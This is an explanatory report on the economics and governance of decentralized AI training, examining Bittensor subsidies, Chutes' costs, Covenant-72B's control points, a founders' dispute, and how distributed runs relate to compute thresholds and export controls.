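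Gaspar (2026) reports in *State of Bittensor* that 67 of Bittensor's 128 subnets burned at least 99% of their miners' rewards in April 2026, and asks whether the network had been overpaying miners. At the time, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on how much money investors moved in and out of it, so a subnet could benefit if its miners had less to sell. Bittensor changed the rule on June 30, 2026, and a subnet's share now shrinks in proportion to what it withholds from its miners, according to Taostats' *Subnet Price and Volume*.

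### Chutes and its subsidy

Bittensor's subsidies are easier to compare with revenue for Chutes, a subnet that runs already trained open models for customers, because it has paying users and competitors with public prices. Chutes does not train models, so its costs don't show how efficient distributed training is.

Pine Analytics' *Peeling back the layers of Bittensor's valuation* (2026) found that Chutes received 14.4% of all new TAO in March 2026, about 518 TAO a day, worth $52 million a year at the price then. Customers paid $1.3 million to $2.4 million a year, so the network added $22 to $40 for every dollar of revenue. Chutes advertised prices 85% below Amazon's. Pine Analytics divided the subsidy by the 101 billion text tokens Chutes processed per day and got $1.41 per million tokens. Competitors charged $0.40 to $0.88 for comparable models, so without the subsidy Chutes would be 1.6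 to 3.5 times as expensive.

This calculation treats the entire subsidy as the cost of running the service. Under the default split, only 41% goes to the miners who operate the chips, or about $0.58 per million tokens of text. The alpha that participants receive may also be worth more than the TAO that enters the pool. According to Gaspar, Chutes's alpha reached about 0.10 TAO in February 2026. At that price, a day's 7,200 alpha were worth 720 TAO, and the miners' share came to $0.80 per million tokens of text. Chutes's chips may therefore cost about as much to run as its competitors charge, and payments to investors and the owner may make up most of the difference.

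The result depends even more on how much Chutes is used. Own Your Mind found a later figure of only 6.8 billion tokens, close to the level before a sudden surge. It could not tell whether a popular model had gone or the highest numbers had been wrong. If that figure is also per day, the miners' part of the same subsidy is $9 to $12 per million tokens.

TAO Daily's *Chutes Emissions Are at a Post-dTAO Low* reports that Chutes's share of new TAO had fallen to its lowest level since February 2025, so Pine Analytics's figure of $52 million a year reflects the subsidy at only one point in time. Chutes's revenue may have grown. In mid-2026, DefiLlama listed fees of about $482,000 in 30 days for Bittensor services including Chutes, or roughly $5.8 million a year. Even if Chutes earned all of this, the $52 million subsidy would be about nine times as large.

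*Bittensor and TAO* (2026) points out that some customers might move to a competitor if the subsidy ended, while others might use Chutes only because it is almost free or asks fewer questions about who they are. In the second group, the subsidy would have created demand that would not last at ordinary prices. Nobody has measured how many customers belong to each group.

Subnet 3 was in a weaker position than Chutes because it had no outside revenue, according to Pine Analytics. Covenant AI gave Covenant-72B away and had not yet launched a paid product, so token holders covered the model's entire cost.

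### Can an early subsidy pay off?

Bittensor's supporters reply that a young network has to attract suppliers before customers. Gaspar, who owns a Bittensor data company and would gain from more interest in the network, reports their view that high rewards bring in the best miners from around the world. He adds that the criticism applies equally to AI companies that lose investors' money for years. If the network becomes valuable later, today's holders could be better off despite the dilution.

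Another reply is that critics misread the payments. TAO Daily's *“The $TAO Bear Case” and the Rebuttal* presents investor Seth Bloomberg's argument that Bittensor's emissions do not flow directly to participants. That is true of new TAO, which goes into the pools, but miners do receive new alpha, which they can sell only because others are willing to buy it.

Pine Analytics answers that Uber and Amazon's cloud business used their early losses to build something customers found hard to leave, such as a network of drivers or a set of business tools. Chutes offers open models through standard software, so a customer can switch to a cheaper provider at no cost. Trained models don't lock users in either, since anyone can download Covenant-72B and use it without buying TAO.

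Suppliers can leave easily too, especially if they rent their chips. A training subsidy can leave behind better software and people who know how to run it. SparseLoCo and the other methods behind Covenant-72B are public and may well lower the cost of future runs. But competitors benefit from them as well, so they don't guarantee that token holders will recover their money.

If the subsidies are building an efficient training network, the GPU time needed per useful FLOP should fall from one run to the next, and faster than in clusters, but so far it has not. Covenant-72B used about 1.8 H100-equivalent hours per 10^18 FLOP, after adjusting for the B200's higher peak speed, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 for INTELLECT-1 more than a year earlier. Covenant-72B was a harder job because it trained a model seven times as large and accepted work from strangers, so comparing it with a second run of the same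 kind would be a fairer test.

Customers should also cover a growing part of the cost. The most promising example is Targon, a subnet that rents out secure computing to businesses. *Bittensor and TAO* puts its projected revenue at $10.4 million a year against $18 million in emissions, a far better ratio than Chutes's. It also reports that Dippy AI, a company with 8.6 million users, moved all its computing to Targon. No auditor has checked the revenue projection, and Targon sells chip time rather than trained models. A similar contract for training would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the customer paid enough to cover the miners' chips.

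The hardest test of whether the network can do without its subsidy will come when the rewards shrink. At the current rate, the next TAO halving is not due until about 2030, but the alpha halvings, which cut participants' pay directly, could reach the oldest subnets as early as 2027, according to Gaspar. A higher token price could hide the effect by keeping miners' dollar income the same. If the dollar value of the rewards fell and miners still supplied as many chips, because customers had made up the difference or the chips had become cheaper to run, the network would no longer need the subsidy that built it.

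## Whether the extra cost buys resistance to control

At the rents Macrocosmos gives, Covenant-72B cost about $4.9 per 10^18 FLOP, compared with $2.04 on rented H100s. Over the whole run, the difference is:

($4.9 − $2.04) × 480,000 ≈ $1.4 million

A buyer might still choose the distributed run if it offered independence that a cluster can't. Supporters of decentralized training say it does, because no single company or government can switch it off. The value of that independence depends on whose control the buyer wants to escape.

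### Control by suppliers, governments and operators

An AI company can withdraw a model, and a cloud company can refuse to rent out chips. Governments can regulate models and chips, or order a company to stop serving someone. The people who run a decentralized network have power too, since they can change its software or rewards.

In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. It believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Access returned about two weeks later,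 after the government relaxed the controls, according to Fortune (2026).

Those customers lost access to a finished model that ran on a company's computers. They could have protected themselves by keeping a second supplier or by downloading an open model, one whose parameters anyone can copy. It doesn't matter where the open model was trained, since K2, which came from a single cluster, is as hard to withdraw as Covenant-72B. As long as somebody keeps releasing good open models, users gain nothing from paying extra for distributed training. It could instead benefit people who want to make new models and can't get a cluster.

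Kryś and colleagues describe another possible group of buyers, the owners of private data such as conversations or recordings from cars. Some of them won't hand their data to an AI company but might let a model train on it where it is stored. Distributed training gives these owners control over their data that an outside cluster can't offer on the same terms.

### The advocates' case

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, doubts that companies will keep releasing good open models. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024), he argues that no company can go on giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train. He expects a few large companies to control the best models unless many smaller participants pool their chips.

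Long also argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) that "the price of training is not the central metric." He reasons that users can easily switch to the best model and that more computation makes better models. If a network that pays its participants can gather more computation than any company, it can train the best model and spread the higher cost over many users.

Long cites Bitcoin as evidence that networks can grow that large. Bitcoin's machines used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts. But mining equipment is cheap for the power it draws, and Epoch AI estimates that all of Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about as much as a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Training Covenant-72B used about 195 chips at a time, so Long's argument depends on growth that training networks have not yet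 achieved.

Long proposes to pay for such growth with models that nobody can download. Each participant would hold part of a model and earn credentials in proportion to the computation they contributed. They could sell these credentials to users. Copying the whole model would have to cost more than training it again. Otherwise, someone could run a copy more cheaply in a data centre, and the credentials would lose their value.

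This would protect the contributors' income, but users would lose the main advantage of an open model. They couldn't keep a copy, so they would lose access if the network failed or changed its terms.

Jake Brukhman, founder of the cryptocurrency investment firm CoinFund, cited the Anthropic order as proof that centralized AI is vulnerable. Stephanie reports in *CoinFund founder says Anthropic order proves AI control risk* that he described a choice between "censorship and unilateral government control" and decentralized systems. In *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026), he presents decentralized networks as a third competitor to the United States and China.

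Brukhman also says that decentralized training is cheaper and nearly as efficient. The estimated bills for the three large runs on pooled servers don't support his claim about cost. He also has a financial interest, since CoinFund has invested in Pluralis (Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma, *Our Investment in Pluralis*).

### What governance researchers expect

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that advanced training will stay in large data centres, which governments can find and inspect. Epoch AI concludes that if a decentralized network can train models up to a certain size, rules enforced only through large data centres will work reliably only for models above that size. Epoch expects smaller companies to train over the internet, possibly producing larger open models that still trail the frontier. It doesn't expect frontier companies to do so, because they can afford more efficient data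 centres.

Kryś and colleagues also worry that dangerous models could become harder to shut down. Nobody can recall an open model, but running one for many users takes specialized chips, usually in data centres where authorities can intervene. A network without a central operator could remove that option. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" because no single participant could stop the model.

Long nevertheless argues that decentralization lowers the overall risk, since more people can see how a model develops and take part in governing it. But a network built to resist unjustified shutdown can ignore any shutdown order, including a justified one. His argument therefore depends on participants agreeing quickly when a model is dangerous, and there is little experience to show whether they would.

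Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good overall. They acknowledge that it could spread power more widely and recommend judging it by the risk it adds to what already exists. If decentralized models stay far behind the frontier and society has good defences against misuse, governments may not need to intervene.

### Points of control in Covenant-72B

A training run can have a central point in its technology, such as a server that every update passes through, or in its organization, such as a team that assigns the work, and Covenant-72B had both kinds.

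| What the run needed | Who could withdraw or change it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with at least eight B200s | Chip suppliers, cloud companies and server owners | Fewer nodes, but the others could continue |
| Online storage for updates | Cloudflare | Training would stop until the project moved its storage |
| Selection of updates | Operator of the main validator | Honest work could go unused |
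| Registration and rewards | Bittensor | Participants could lose their pay |
| Data, model design and schedule | Covenant AI | Participants would have to accept the changes or leave |

Lidin and colleagues required eight B200s per node, which excluded almost all home users, although TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* describes the contributors as using commodity GPUs and ordinary home internet connections. B200s are data-centre chips, and US export controls have restricted sales of such hardware to China. Anyone renting them also depends on a company being willing to supply them. Pluralis-8B depended less on such suppliers because most of its nodes used consumer cards.

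Every participant in Covenant-72B stored its updates with the US company Cloudflare. The validator and the other nodes downloaded them from there, so participants didn't need direct connections to one another and could upload at different times. Relying on Cloudflare also meant that one company could interrupt the run. An interruption could have been temporary, since the nodes had their own copies of the model and the project could have moved to another storage service.

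*Bittensor Protocol* (2025) quotes Bittensor's white paper, which calls the network's currency censorship-resistant and says that miners can work "globally and anonymously". But a currency that is hard to censor doesn't protect a training run from losing its chips or storage.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B, whereas the earlier INTELLECT-1 and Consilience-40B runs accepted only approved participants. With at least 70 participants, Covenant-72B didn't depend on any one of them. But participants had little say in the model. When progress slowed late in the run, for example, the Covenant AI team changed how strongly the merged updates affected the model.

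### Covenant AI's dispute with Bittensor's founder

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 after a dispute over who controlled the network. Three people, known as the triumvirate, jointly held the keys for approving its software upgrades. Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, called this arrangement "decentralization theatre". According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), he accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the triumvirate and making changes on his own. The two had worked together before, and both co-wrote the first paper on Gauntlet with Lidin and colleagues.

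Dare said Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taken away the company's control of its discussion channels and declared its infrastructure obsolete. He also accused Steeves of selling tokens during conflicts to pressure the company.

The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves wrote in reply the next day, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions." He said he had sold some of his tokens because Covenant AI's subnets weren't running and were burning almost all of their miners' rewards. He said the sale affected the payments the same way anyone else's would, and amounted to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams.

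Steeves admitted that he had stopped Dare from deleting posts in a discussion channel, but said that the posts contained honest criticism and that he later restored Dare's ability to delete them. He said he didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure meant. He did not answer the broader claim that he controlled the triumvirate.

Both men could be partly right about the payments. Under Bittensor's rules at the time, a large holder could reduce a subnet's share of new TAO by selling tokens, without any special access. Other investors could also sell, but might not have held enough tokens to have much effect. The size of the sale is also unclear. Another subnet's owner, quoted by TAO Daily, put it at roughly 5% of Steeves's holdings, but Steeves's own figure of 1% is a different measure.

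The dispute also showed how much power a subnet's owner has. Within hours of the announcement, Dare sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million. Gaspar reports that Covenant AI's subnet tokens fell by as much as 40% almost at once. TAO itself dropped 15% in two hours. Miners who had kept their rewards lost money because of a decision they had no vote in.

Gaspar, who has a business interest in Bittensor, thinks Steeves refuted many of the accusations. But Gaspar describes the triumvirate as a group with ties to Bittensor's early team that can propose and carry out upgrades. In February, before the dispute, Steeves had presented a plan to replace the triumvirate with a rotating group and fully decentralize governance by the end of 2026. The plan implies that control was still fairly concentrated when Covenant AI left.

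Steeves has since proposed that subnet owners lock up their tokens to keep their position. Investors would then see when an owner was preparing to sell. Gaspar points out that owners might still be able to sell locked tokens through private deals.

Covenant-72B remained available after Covenant AI left because the company had already released the model and its training methods, which a cluster's owner could also have done. Others soon began training a 1-billion-parameter model on the same subnet, but decentralization had not protected participants from the people running the network.

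### How far Covenant-72B was from the legal thresholds

Covenant-72B used too little training compute to fall under the rules that target the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings additional safety duties. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

| Threshold | Compared with Covenant-72B | Time at Covenant-72B's training speed |
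|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | about 20 times as much | 4.6 years |
| California, 10^26 FLOP | about 200 times as much | 46 years |

Both laws count computation wherever the chips are, so distributed training did not exempt Covenant-72B. The same model trained in a single cluster would also have been below both thresholds. The EU's lighter duties for general-purpose models start much lower, with 10^23 FLOP as the European Commission's rough guide, and Covenant-72B used almost five times that.

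A distributed run can reach a threshold with a weaker model than a cluster run would, because the laws' thresholds are based on total computation, regardless of how useful it was. For example, if a model takes 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train in a cluster, a distributed run with a quality ratio of 0.67 needs 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, just above the EU threshold.

If the largest decentralized runs kept growing 20-fold a year, they would pass the EU threshold about a year after Covenant-72B and California's less than two years after it. Catching up with frontier companies would be much harder, because their runs keep growing too. A network running at Folding@home's peak speed would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 48 days, but Kryś and colleagues caution that such a network's raw speed doesn't translate directly into AI training, which is a very different kind of work.

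### Who a higher cost deters

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that training over ordinary internet links costs about three times as much as centralized training. Whether that extra cost stops a developer depends on the developer's alternatives.

Suppose a model would be worth $10 million to its developer and cost $2 million to train in a cluster or $6 million over the internet. A profit-seeking firm that could use either would choose the cluster, because it would gain $8 million instead of $4 million. A developer barred from large clusters would still gain $4 million from the distributed run, so cost would deter it only above $10 million.

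Open models reduce the value of training a new one. If a free model already provided $7 million of the $10 million in value, training another would add only $3 million, too little to justify spending $6 million. Import AI considered Covenant-72B old-fashioned by the time it appeared, which shows how serious this competition is. The developers most likely to pay the premium are therefore those who need something no open model offers or who value independence for its own sake.

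Large companies that split a training run across their own data centres have a much smaller extra cost, but this doesn't make them independent of governments, and they have the most to lose by breaking the law.

The inefficiency that makes distributed training more expensive also makes tracking chips more useful. Covenant-72B used 2.4 times as many chip-hours per FLOP as a cluster with an MFU of 40%. At that rate, a job that needs 1,000 chips in a cluster would need 2,400 in a distributed run to finish on the same day. If export controls limited the developer to 1,500 chips, it could meet the deadline only with a cluster. Buying or renting more chips also leaves more records with sellers and cloud companies. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power, and that governments could help them share this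 information.

Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain relevant. Low-communication training changes how developers can connect their chips, but it doesn't reduce the number they need. The researchers suggest that controls could also place more emphasis on chip memory and the fast links inside servers. Covenant-72B depended on both because its nodes held full replicas of the model. Better training methods could weaken these controls and lower costs by reducing the number of extra chips a distributed run needs.
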